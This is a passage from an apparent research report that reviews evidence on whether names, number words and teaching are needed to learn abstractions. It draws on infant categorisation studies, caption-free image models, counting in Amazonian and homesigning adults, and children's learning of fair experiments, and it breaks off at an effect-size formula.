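Parents name only a small share of what a child sees, so names could hardly explain how children learn categories at home if every example needed one. LaTourrette and Waxman (2019) tested whether naming a few examples is enough. They showed four groups of 24 two-year-olds six members of a family of invented creatures. The table gives each group's average preference for a creature from outside the family.

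| Creatures named | Novelty preference |
|---|---|
| All six | 59% |
| None | 49% |
| The first two | 59% |
| The last two | 52% |

Two names at the beginning worked as well as six. The last two groups saw the same creatures and heard the same number of names, so only the order of the information differed. An early name apparently gave children a first idea of the category, which they could fill in with the unnamed creatures that followed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, adults similarly found a rule more often when they saw the easy examples first.

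The difference between 59% and 52% could be due to chance, however, since it fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08). The children who heard names first did better than chance and those who heard them last didn't, but that is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two groups would be.

In a follow-up, *Sparse labels, no problems*, LaTourrette and Waxman (2022) made the task more like everyday life by mixing unrelated objects in with the creatures, and 24 new children still averaged 58%. Children scored 66% with one family of creatures but only 52% with the other, a difference the researchers hadn't expected and had too few children to investigate. In a second study with 50 children, a few early names were also enough for learning two families at once.

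### Finding the card on the matching shelf

The members of these categories share visible features, even if the features are subtle. The middle shelf of a bookcase and the middle child in a family share no visible features, only the relation "in the middle", so a learner has to compare how things are arranged and ignore the things themselves. This relation comes closer to an abstraction than anything in the experiments with babies.

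Loewenstein and Gentner (2005), in *Relational language and the development of relational mapping*, showed preschool children two boxes, each with places for a card on, in and under it. The experimenter put a card in one of these places at the first box, and the child had to find the winning card in the same place at the second. For some children, the experimenter named the place, as in "I'm putting this on the box." Others heard only "I'm putting this here." Both groups saw where the card went, but the children who heard the spatial words found the winning card more often.

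Slightly older children managed the simple version without the words, but the words helped them when the researchers made the task harder by placing objects in the boxes so that the matching object was in the wrong position. "Top", "middle" and "bottom" also worked better than "on", "in" and "under", probably because the first three describe positions in a single ordered system. When the researchers tested children again a few days later without the words, those who had heard them earlier still did better.

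The child could already see the card's position, so the word added no fact about this particular card. But unlike "here", it could have indicated which aspect of the scene mattered. Because the children already knew the words, the experiment shows that a familiar word can help a child use a relation, but not whether children would have learned the relation without ever hearing a word for it.

Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (2013). They studied deaf children in Istanbul who couldn't hear speech and whose parents had not exposed them to a sign language. The children communicated with their own gestures, called homesigns. One group's homesigns did not express spatial relations. A second group did worse on a task like the one with the boxes than hearing Turkish children with matching scores on another test of thinking.

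This is the strongest evidence in this area that a lack of words leaves a lasting gap, because the children had years of experience with shelves, boxes and things inside other things. But children without a shared language miss explanations, stories and questions as well as words for positions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these losses. Worse performance also doesn't show that the children never acquired the concept.

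### Names that add no information

Most experiments on naming don't show whether a name made a category easier to find or gave the learner new information. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) separated the two in *Language Is Not Just for Talking*. Adults saw pictures of aliens and had to learn which kind to approach and which to avoid. After each answer, they heard a sound that indicated whether they were right. Some also saw or heard an invented name for the alien's kind, "leebish" or "grecious".

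The names were redundant. With only two kinds of alien, anyone who heard the sound already knew which kind this one was, and the kind determined the name. If C is the category and N the name, then

H(N | C) = 0

where H(N | C) is the uncertainty about the name that remains for someone who knows the category. In the experiment by Althaus and Westermann, by contrast, the names carried up to five bits that the babies couldn't get anywhere else.

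The adults who got names learned faster, although both groups had the same pictures, practice and feedback. They also kept their advantage in a later test without names. So the names must have changed how people used the information they already had. They may have helped people notice the features that aliens of one kind shared, or keep the two kinds distinct in memory.

In a second experiment, people learned where each kind of alien lived instead of what it was called. The location was just as redundant as the name but did not help, so an extra thing to associate with each category is not enough by itself. Adults have spent their lives learning that things with the same name belong together, which may explain why names helped and locations didn't. If so, the experiment is better evidence about people who already have a language than about how a first language gets started.

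People who heard no names also learned the categories within the same session. The redundant names sped up learning, as the manual did for Frostbite players, but weren't necessary for it.

### Pictures with and without captions

Image models allow a comparison that nobody could make with children, because researchers can take names away from the whole of a learner's experience. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet together with their captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption similar, and those for mismatched pairs different. For picture i in a batch, the loss is

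Lᵢ = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar picture i is to caption j. Suppose a photograph of a whale scores 2 with its own caption, 1 with a caption about a boat and 0 with one about a cake. The model then gives the right caption a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.41. To lower it, the model has to find features of the picture that predict what people write about it, much as Bengio's child learns to predict the word "mammal".

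CLIP could sort photographs into categories it had not been specifically trained on, about as accurately as an earlier network trained on more than a million labelled examples of those categories. For several years, systems that answer questions about pictures also worked better when their visual input came from models trained on captions rather than on images alone. This is weaker evidence for the value of names than it first seemed, because the two types of model had learned from different pictures. The models trained on captions had often learned from billions of pictures from all over the web, while the others had usually learned from a few million photographs of single objects.

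Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, removed this difference by training both types on the same two billion pictures. Their main model without captions used DINOv2, which trains a network to give matching descriptions of different views of one picture, such as two crops of the same dog photo. To test what the networks had learned, they froze each one, connected it to the same language model, trained the combination to answer questions, and scored it on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

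Captions still gave an advantage with networks of two billion parameters (first two rows of the table). This advantage came almost entirely from questions about charts, documents and other text in pictures.

| Training | Pictures used | Average score | Score on text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With captions | All | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Without captions | All | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Without captions | The 50.3% that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
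| Without captions | The 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

The gap closed as the networks grew. Networks trained with captions improved little beyond three billion parameters, while those trained without them kept improving up to seven billion, the largest size Fan and colleagues tried. From five billion upwards, the networks without captions had the higher average score. The largest of these also caught up on text and charts after training on eight billion pictures instead of two billion. A second method, in which the network fills in missing patches of a picture, improved with size in the same way.

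A larger network with more training did as well without captions, so captions had made learning more efficient but had not supplied anything that pictures lack. The kind of images also mattered. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a smaller and less varied set of images, the networks did worse, and larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

The last two rows of the table complicate this conclusion. Choosing the right pictures helped the network more than captions did, even though it was trained on each picture in the smallest set about 77 times. These pictures contain a lot of writing, on things like shop signs, labelled diagrams and bar charts, so a network can be exposed to a great deal of human language without captions. The makers of the collection had also used the words in captions to select a wide and balanced range of subjects. And most of the pictures exist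 only because somebody thought the subject worth photographing. The networks trained without captions were therefore not fully unaided learners in this report's sense.

This matters less for ordinary objects. With a simple final layer trained on labelled photographs, the best network trained without captions sorted ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object with 86.5% accuracy, and a leading model trained with captions scored 86.4%. The final layer can only weigh features the network already has, so the network trained without captions had learned features that separate dogs from cats, and one kind of dog from another, before it was given any names.

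### Through one child's eyes

Two billion pictures are far more than a child needs, and they look nothing like what a child sees. For a closer comparison, researchers have used SAYCam, a set of videos that three young children recorded with head-mounted cameras.

In 2024, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from one of these children and the accompanying speech, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period. The model learned to match video frames with speech in much the same way as CLIP. When tested on matching a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also recognise some objects that looked different from those in the child's home.

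The names contributed less to this model's categories than the result may suggest. Its visual part had already learned from the same child's video without any speech. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on this visual part with labelled frames, the classifier did better than the full model. The visual part had already learned many of the categories before speech was added, so the model mostly had to learn which word went with which category.

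In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, without any speech, to see how much they could learn from vision alone. The best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, and learned some broad categories as well as narrow ones. The gap may be due to the lack of names, the smaller variety of objects in one child's life, or the blur and tilt caused by a toddler's head movements.

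Success with one child could have been luck, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, trained models on the recordings of each of the three children. The recordings totaled more than 500 hours, and the speech was transcribed automatically. With several network designs, the models learned to connect words with objects and to extend the words to new examples. The way they learned varied with the child whose recordings they were trained on.

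None of these models can interact with the objects it is shown. A toddler can pick up a ball, drop it and look at the other side, which may make the category easier to learn. If a passive network can form everyday object categories from a small part of one child's experience, without any words, a real child should need names for them even less.

### Which categories need a name?

Learners don't need names to form categories whose members look alike, such as horses or balls. Babies form these categories without hearing names, and neural networks do so without captions. Names can still speed up learning by drawing attention to what the examples share.

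Names are necessary in one sense when observation alone can't determine where a category ends. Nothing in Althaus and Westermann's pictures made two groups more correct than one. Similarly, a child can't learn just by looking at tomatoes whether the family counts them as fruit or vegetables. Learners need other people in these cases because the name carries information about a convention, not because the category is hard to find, so such cases don't support Bengio's claim about poor solutions.

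Bengio's example of mammals lies between these, because mammals can look very different but share traits such as feeding their young on milk. Althaus and Westermann cite evidence that older children use names to group animals that look different and to separate ones that look alike. This shows that names help with such categories. Showing that names are needed would require a comparison with children who had years of the relevant experience but no word for the category. No ethical experiment could create such a group, but similar groups already exist. The homesigning children in Istanbul lack words about space, and whole communities of adults lack words about number.

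## Exact number among people without counting words

Exact number is an abstraction, because seven sheep, seven knocks and seven days share nothing that anyone can see or hear. Everyone handles sets of objects from infancy, but some adults have never learned a list of counting words, which makes a natural experiment possible. If experience alone leads people to exact number, these adults should have found it.

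### What babies and animals can do untaught

Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) summarise the psychologist Susan Carey's view that people and other animals share two ways of handling quantity. One keeps exact track of up to three objects. The other gives rough estimates of the size of larger sets.

To test whether a child can keep track of a few objects, an experimenter pretends to put three toys into a box but leaves one out. A child who has kept track takes out two and keeps searching for the third. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* lists evidence of this ability in monkeys, fish and horses. It also reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were exposed to their first language late did worse even with such small sets, so the ability may depend partly on language.

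As for rough estimates, Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, found that babies noticed the difference between 8 dots and 16 but not between 8 and 12. Adults who have no time to count also make errors that grow with the size of the set. Researchers measure this with the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the estimates / size of the set

When adults estimate a number of objects without counting, the standard deviation of their estimates is typically about 0.15 times the actual number. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone estimating this way gives exactly the right number about 60% of the time for 4 objects, 26% for 10 and 13% for 20.

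A person who understands exact number knows that a set of 20 no longer has 20 objects if one is removed. They also know that every number has a next one, and that two sets are equal in number if their members pair off with none left over. Estimation can't provide this knowledge, because 19 objects and 20 objects look the same.

### Matching batteries and balloons

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) reported that there were fewer than 200 of them, that almost all spoke only their own language, and that they had words for roughly "one", roughly "two" and "many".

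Gordon asked seven people to match sets of objects by laying out batteries, though most of the data came from four men. When they copied a simple row of batteries, they were right about 75% of the time for the largest sets. In most of the harder versions, such as copying a row that pointed away from them, accuracy fell to zero for the largest sets. But their average answers were nearly perfect, so they had understood the task. The coefficient of variation was about 0.15, the same as for college students when they estimate. Gordon concluded that people without number words can't represent even four or five exactly, and that this is a rare case of a language preventing its speakers from grasping a concept.

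Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) found in *Number as a cognitive technology* that the Pirahã words are even vaguer than Gordon thought. When the researchers laid out spools of thread one by one, everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few" or "fewer", which leaves the language with no word even for "one".

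The researchers then asked 14 adults to match spools with balloons. Nine of them also did the last task in the table.

| How the participant saw the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even row | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

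People with only a vague sense of quantity would have settled for nearly the right number of balloons in the first two tasks. Frank and colleagues therefore conclude that the Pirahã understand exact equality but can't keep track of an exact number across a gap in time or space. They suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled around on an uneven surface.

They also point out that anyone can pass the first task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without knowing how many there are. Before the test, one experimenter had demonstrated the task with two and three spools, placing each balloon directly in front of a spool. Frank and colleagues doubt that such practice explains the better results, because the errors in Gordon's study grew with the size of the set, whereas people who misunderstood the task would have made errors at random. But the demonstration may have taught participants this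 method as well as explaining the task, so they may not have found it on their own.

The result is still disputed. *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, from Cognition and Culture, reports that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment and that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did not believe the result. When another team repeated the simplest task, Pirahã speakers again failed to match more than three objects consistently. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews all three studies, supports Gordon's view that language is important for recognising larger quantities exactly.

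### Number words without counting

The Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have expressions for the numbers from one to five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 Mundurukú, including children, and compared them with ten French speakers. The Mundurukú word for five means something like "a handful". When shown five dots, the Mundurukú used it only 28% of the time, and they also used it for six, seven, eight or nine dots.

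The Mundurukú were good at estimating. Even the youngest group correctly chose the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots 70.5% of the time. Participants also watched two sets of dots drop into a can and judged whether the total was larger than a third set. Every group was right at least 80.7% of the time, and the Mundurukú as a whole were as precise as the French.

Exact subtraction was much harder. Participants saw some dots go into a can and some come out, then pointed to a picture of what was left, which was always zero, one or two dots. The Mundurukú were almost always right when fewer than four dots had gone in. With eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. French participants did only slightly worse with larger numbers. The Mundurukú had words for all the possible remainders, so their difficulty was keeping track of the larger sets.

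A few number names are therefore not enough. Pica and colleagues think people need a counting routine, in which they pair each object with the next word in a fixed sequence. Some Mundurukú could match dots to their fingers and toes when asked, but they did so slowly and rarely.

### Adults who live among people who count

The Pirahã and Mundurukú may have little use for exact numbers, so their results can't show whether the lack of words or the lack of need matters. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf Nicaraguans in their twenties who had the need but not the words. All four had paid jobs and communicated only through homesigns. They could tell which of two banknotes was worth more, and three of them did better than chance on every money task, including comparisons such as nine 10-unit coins against a 100-unit note.

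The researchers showed the homesigners cards with different numbers of items and asked how many there were. The homesigners held up the right number of fingers every time for one, two or three items, but only 44% of the time for larger sets, even with no time limit. When they had to match sets, they were right 93% of the time for small sets and 33% for larger ones. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had not gone to school scored 91% on the larger sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor missed schooling can explain the whole gap.

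In another task, an experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and showed the number on her fingers. If she then stirred the objects, left them alone, or removed one and put it back, the homesigners repeated her number 97% of the time. If she took one object away or doubled the set, they never repeated it. They nearly always changed their answer in the right direction, though often to the wrong number.

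So they understood that a set has an exact size and that removing one object changes it, but they lacked a dependable way to work out that size. They sometimes used their fingers to keep track of objects they could see, but none did so for a series of knocks, when a tally would have helped most. They also didn't line up their own counters next to the experimenter's, as the Pirahã had done after a demonstration. Even after years among people who counted, they had not reached a general method.

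### How children find out what "five" means

Children who grow up with a count list also take a long time to understand it. Many can recite the first few numbers at two but don't fully understand counting until about four, according to *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic*. Researchers track this with the give-a-number task, in which an experimenter asks the child for a certain number of objects from a pile. At first, children give an arbitrary handful. They then learn to give exactly one, then two, then three and sometimes four. After that, they no longer learn numbers one at a time and can use counting to give any number they can count to.

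Carey's explanation is that the memorised list serves as a scaffold. The words start out as little more than a nonsense rhyme in a fixed order. Children attach the first three or so to small sets, which they can already track exactly. They then notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and they extend this to the rest of the list:

if a word means n, the next word means n + 1

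With this rule, a child can work out what "eight" means even if no one has ever pointed out a set of eight. An unaided learner would have to invent an ordered list of symbols before noticing the pattern, because sets of objects don't come with one. On this account, adults supply the list well before the child can make sense of it, whereas babies in experiments on visual categories hear the names while looking at examples.

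Knowing the list of number words is not enough. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) studied children of the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. Children who could give exactly four objects, but not five, could typically recite about 15 number words, so something other than a shortage of words was holding them back. Children in the United States usually master counting by age four, but most Tsimane' children made little progress before about age seven, when many start school. Boni and colleagues cite a larger set of data in which every child who had mastered counting had been to school. Schooling may not be the cause, though, because it increases with age and families who send children to school may differ in other ways.

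A child who counts correctly may not fully understand exact number. *Identifying potential palaeolithic artificial memory systems via Spatial statistics* cites evidence that children can count out sets on request before they understand exactly when two sets are equal.

### Is the concept there before the words?

Spelke (2017) explains in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* that the psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel believe evolution gave people the concept of natural number, so children have to learn only which word goes with which number. Butterworth and Reeve support this view in *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks* by separating the general idea that sets have exact sizes from the idea of a particular size, such as six.

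In an experiment by Sarnecka and Gelman, children who couldn't yet give six objects on request saw six dolls go into a box and heard that there were six. They typically still said "six" after someone shook the box, but chose another number word, usually the wrong one, after someone added or removed a doll. The homesigners behaved in much the same way without knowing any number words.

In *Numerical thought with and without words* (2008), Butterworth and colleagues also tested children who had grown up without counting words, speakers of the Australian languages Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa. Children with few number words did as well as others at remembering how many counters they had seen, matching numbers across senses, adding without words and sharing. Older children did better than younger ones, so the tests could detect differences in ability. If exact number depended on counting words,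 the children without them should have done worse on sets larger than three or four.

The follow-up by Butterworth and Reeve suggests how some of them succeeded. It included 45 children aged four to seven, 13 of whom spoke English. An experimenter placed up to nine counters on a mat and covered them, and the child had to make another mat look the same. The Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers did as well as the English speakers but more often put the counters back in their original places. Butterworth and Reeve acknowledge that a child who remembers where each counter was will put out the right number without knowing what it is. This weakens the memory task as evidence for exact number, but remembering positions doesn't explain success at matching across senses, since a series of sounds has no layout to copy.

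These children are also a less clear case than the homesigners. Anindilyakwa has number words up to twenty, which its speakers traditionally learn in adolescence, and a commentary on the PARADISEC website included a request for more information about the language the children had heard.

Frank and colleagues take a position between Carey's and Gelman and Gallistel's. They see number words as a technology for remembering and communicating particular quantities, not as the source of the idea of exact quantity. A companion paper by Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, offers good evidence for this. English speakers who were prevented from counting during matching tasks performed much like the Pirahã. These speakers had the concept of exact number, so failing such a task can't show that the Pirahã lack it.

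The experiment also bears on whether people keep the ability once the help is gone. Adults can count without a teacher because they remember the number words, but they still need those words to do it. In Bengio's scheme, by contrast, a hint moves the learner to a better solution that experience can then maintain without further hints.

These findings suggest that people need little or no help to grasp that adding or removing one object changes a set, since the homesigners had this idea. But people seem to need some system of symbols to work out and remember a particular large number reliably, and those without one rarely do so. It is harder to settle whether Carey is right that the list also creates the rule "one more each time", because nobody has found a good way to test for that rule in people who have no list.

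### Schooling, practice and need

Comparing whole cultures leaves many explanations open, because cultures differ in more than their counting words. The Pirahã, for example, also don't track age in years or use money or units of measurement. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by comparing adults within one people, the Tsimane', some of whom can count much further than others.

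The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* describes a test of 15 people who could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20 and 15 who could count past 40. Participants had to match a row of pebbles with a row of their own, laid either alongside it or at right angles to it. The researchers added a pebble after each correct answer and removed one after each error.

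With the rows side by side, the high-counters made no mistakes, while the low-counters were right 70% of the time for sets of more than five. With the rows at right angles, the low-counters began to lose track between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high-counters after 28. Each person switched from exact matching to estimation at or below the highest number they could count to.

Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language enables large exact number concepts. The evidence is strong but not unambiguous, because nobody assigned people at random to learn more number words. Adults with more schooling, or more use for numbers, could have become better at both counting and matching. But those differences don't easily explain why each person's matching became inaccurate within their own counting range. The task also tests whether people can produce an exact number, which is different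 from understanding that one exists.

Speakers of Awetý, in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, do have counting words, by contrast. They have little formal schooling in mathematics, mostly barter rather than buy, and have no words for weeks or months. But in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that their count list goes up to exactly twenty. On sets of up to 20, twelve speakers matched scattered blocks correctly 94.6% of the time and blocks in a row about 96% of the time. When they heard different numbers of knocks, presented in random order, and had to lay out a block for each knock, they were right 87.5% of the time. Twelve Brazilian Portuguese speakers scored somewhat higher, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real.

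The Awetý speakers had a count list without much schooling or commerce, and could match large sets exactly. The homesigners couldn't, though they used money and had daily contact with people who counted, and they had no count list. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012) report in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* that unschooled Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea also have precise number concepts. These comparisons make it less likely that schooling or need alone explains exact number. They can't show that number words are responsible, since the homesigners also lacked a shared language. Other symbols may also work. Young, a science writer for the British Psychological Society, points out that the counters on an abacus can represent very large numbers without words.

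### Many inventions, few inventors

People must have developed the first count list without being taught one. Gordon describes several of the systems that people have used. Some peoples count 20 or 30 places on the body in order. Many use their fingers as a base, as in our system of tens. The Gumulgal of the South Seas reportedly counted "1, 2, 2 and 1, 2 and 2", a pattern that could in principle continue for ever.

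The Awetý number words show how such a system can grow out of small steps. The expression for seven roughly means that a pair of fingers has crossed over to the other hand, and the expression for twenty means "our feet are complete". Speakers look at their hands and then their feet as they count. *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude* found that four of 24 Pitjantjatjara speakers in Australia named sets of up to twelve without error by combining words for smaller numbers, such as "three two" for five.

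Matching fingers to objects is useful before anyone names the results, and a few number names are useful before anyone extends them into a list. Because people can recognise the value of each part, counting suits the exchange of partial discoveries that Bengio describes. Counting systems can also spread between peoples. Anindilyakwa speakers appear to have adopted their base-five system from Macassan traders who visited the coast from about the seventeenth century.

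Humans can therefore reach this abstraction, but most people who have it learned it from someone else. It is uncertain how rarely people discover it unaided. Even if half of all adults in the homesigners' position worked out a general way of counting, there would be about a 6% chance that none of four did. The Pirahã are a larger group, but they can't be treated as hundreds of separate trials because they share a way of life in which a new counting method might be of little use to its inventor and soon be forgotten.

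## Teaching children to design a fair experiment

The control-of-variables strategy means changing one thing in an experiment and keeping everything else the same. It is an abstraction because it applies to experiments that look very different, such as tests of fertilisers, paper aeroplanes and headache pills. Researchers have often studied lessons in this strategy by randomly choosing which schoolchildren get them. They can't study counting words this way, because they can't randomly assign people to grow up without them.

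### Why an unfair test looks like a fair one

In the best-known version of the task, a child has two wooden ramps and tries to find out what makes a ball roll further. Each ramp can be steep or shallow, with a rough or smooth surface and a long or short run, and the child can use a golf ball or a rubber ball. Suppose the child rolls a golf ball down a steep, smooth, short ramp and a rubber ball down a shallow, rough, long one. If the golf ball goes further, the steepness might be the reason, but so might the surface, the ball or some combination. To test steepness, the child should make one ramp steep and the other shallow, and keep everything else the same.

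Each ramp has four two-way choices, so there are 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 ways to set up the pair, and only 16 are fair tests of steepness. A child who sets the ramps to different steepnesses but chooses everything else at random has a one in eight chance of a fair test.

The result of an unfair test doesn't reveal the mistake, since one ball usually rolls further than the other whether or not the test is fair. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) gives this as a reason to teach the strategy directly, because children who change several things at once get no sign from the materials that anything is wrong. The task is more forgiving than finding a hidden parity, because two unfair tests of the same question may give conflicting answers, but a child has to notice the conflict and blame the method for it.

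Children can also misunderstand what the experiment is for. *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy* (Schwichow, Croker and colleagues, 2016) describes pupils who think "fair" means that the two set-ups must be identical, so they test nothing. Others try to make a ball go as far as possible instead of finding out what affects the distance. Even adults often do badly when the facts conflict with what they already believe.

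Ordinary schooling doesn't reliably teach children to design fair experiments. *Bridging Research and Practice* (Toth, Klahr and Chen, 2000) reports that fourth graders, aged about nine or ten, scored less than 50% on tests of the strategy for doing so, even in schools with strong science programmes. They still did well above chance, so many had a partial grasp of it. Training experiments from the 1970s onwards showed that teaching can help children reason this way earlier. In 1958 the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had argued that it couldn't, and that children had to wait until adolescence.

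### Help from a tutor

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had taken a more hopeful view of teaching in the early 1930s. He argued that a test taken alone shows only what a child has already mastered, while the child's performance with help shows what they are about to master. Two children might both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old alone. With leading questions and demonstrations, one might reach the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only that of a nine-year-old. He called the gap between unaided and aided performance the "zone of proximal development".

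This is a weaker claim than Bengio's. A child who needs help with a problem today might solve it alone next year even if nobody helps in the meantime. Vygotsky believed that good teaching drives this development, but measuring the gap between what a child can do alone and with help doesn't show that it does.

In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described such help as "scaffolding", because a tutor puts it up while the child needs it and takes it down afterwards. They watched a tutor help 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor left as much as possible to the child, gave advice when the child got stuck, and stepped in more directly if the advice didn't work. She mostly had to show the three-year-olds what to do, while older children often needed only a spoken reminder.

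Wood and colleagues noticed that, besides demonstrating, a tutor gets the child interested, reduces the number of choices, keeps the child working towards the goal, and points out how an attempt differs from a correct one. They also found that the youngest children were better at recognising correctly joined blocks than at joining them. Learners who can recognise a solution can benefit from practice because they can tell when they have succeeded. An unfair test with ramps doesn't show learners their mistake the way blocks that don't fit do.

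All 30 children had the tutor, so the study describes good help but does not measure its effect. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with children who worked alone.

### One lesson with ramps

In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), Klahr and Nigam made this comparison with 112 third and fourth graders. Every child first designed four experiments with the ramps. An experimenter then showed the children in the direct-instruction group several more, some fair and some unfair. The experimenter asked whether they could "tell for sure" from each one that something made a difference, then explained why they could or couldn't.

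Children in the discovery group kept designing their own experiments. They knew what they were trying to find out but got no examples, explanations or feedback, so they were nearly unaided. Both groups handled the ramps themselves, so the comparison wasn't between active and passive learning. Finally, all the children designed four more experiments without feedback, including two that tested the surface of the ramp, which the lesson hadn't covered.

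Klahr and Nigam left out of this comparison eight children who had designed four fair tests at the start. Among the other 104, the average number of fair tests rose from 1.0 to 3.1 in the instruction group and from 0.6 to 1.5 in the discovery group. The researchers counted a child as having mastered the strategy if at least three of the child's last four experiments were fair. Forty of the 52 children in the instruction group met this standard (77%), compared with 12 of the 52 in the discovery group (23%). Among children who had begun with no more than one fair test, the figures were 69% and 15%.

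About a week later, an experimenter who didn't know which group each child had been in showed everyone two posters from a science fair. One was about whether holes in a Ping-Pong ball affect how far it flies, and the other compared the memories of boys and girls. Both described badly flawed research, and the children had to suggest improvements. The table gives the average number of valid criticisms.

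| Child's result with the ramps | Children | All criticisms | Without those about controlling variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already an expert | 8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Mastered it by discovery | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Mastered it by instruction | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Didn't master it, discovery | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Didn't master it, instruction | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

Klahr and Nigam found that children who had mastered the strategy did better with the posters than those who hadn't, and that children who mastered it by either route had statistically similar scores. They conclude that what children learn matters more than how they learn it. They found no support for Piaget's claim that teaching children something they could have discovered for themselves keeps them from understanding it completely.

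The evidence that the two routes are equally good is weak, though. Only 12 children had mastered the strategy by discovery, so the true difference on the first score could be anything from about two points in favour of instruction to four in favour of discovery. The two sets of children also weren't comparable, since the quarter who worked the strategy out alone were probably more able, on average, than the three quarters who learned it from a lesson.

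Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem, because children were assigned to them at random. From the figures in the table, the instruction group made an average of 11.5 criticisms and the discovery group 10.2, or 7.0 and 6.6 without criticisms about controlling variables. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The lesson more than tripled the number of children who could design fair tests, but Klahr and Nigam's figures provide little evidence that it made the group better at judging other aspects of research. The children who mastered the strategy may already have been better at judging those aspects.

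### Ten weeks of practice

A single session gives children little time to discover a principle of scientific method. Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, followed three groups of 15 fourth graders for much longer. One group spent 12 sessions over 10 weeks on problems they could solve effectively only by controlling variables. A second group did the same after a lesson on the strategy, and a third had the lesson but no further practice.

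Dean and Kuhn conclude that the lesson was neither necessary nor sufficient for children to learn the strategy well and keep it. They describe children as learning gradually and consolidating the strategy by using it. With 15 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of the lesson. But the experiment counts against the idea that most children never master the strategy without a lesson, because practice alone could be enough.

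Even that practice included some help, because Dean and Kuhn had chosen problems that rewarded controlling variables. In everyday life, people often do well by changing several things at once. Someone with a headache who takes a pill, drinks some water and lies down may feel better without wondering which of them worked. In a blog post on discovery learning, the teacher David Wees says that whoever chooses an activity or designs its materials has already given the learner an enormous amount of help.

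A very small hint can also have a large effect. Kuhn and Dean (2005) had middle-school pupils investigate problems with several variables, and suggested that some of them choose one variable to find out about. These pupils made controlled comparisons and drew valid conclusions much more often than the others. The suggestion didn't mention keeping the other variables fixed, so the pupils still had to work that out. It seems to have directed their attention to questions that lead naturally to a fair test, such as "Does steepness matter?" rather than "How can I make the ball go far?"

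Kuhn and Dean also object that Klahr and Nigam didn't report whether children continued to use the strategy in later situations that called for it. Results from other studies are mixed. In 1999, Zhe Chen and David Klahr found that children who had a similar lesson still did better than untaught children seven months later, on a test of experimental design in a different setting. Mari Strand-Cary and Klahr (2008) again found that explicit explanations helped children learn more than less guided practice did. But Schwichow and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the benefit of teaching can disappear after a year or more.

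A gap between taught and untaught children can close because the taught children forget, in which case the ability hasn't outlasted the help, or because the untaught children catch up, in which case the help only saved time. Dean and Kuhn's results make both explanations plausible, since one of their groups had a lesson but no practice and another learned from practice alone.

### Averages over many experiments

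To combine results from different tests, researchers express each difference between two groups as an effect size:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

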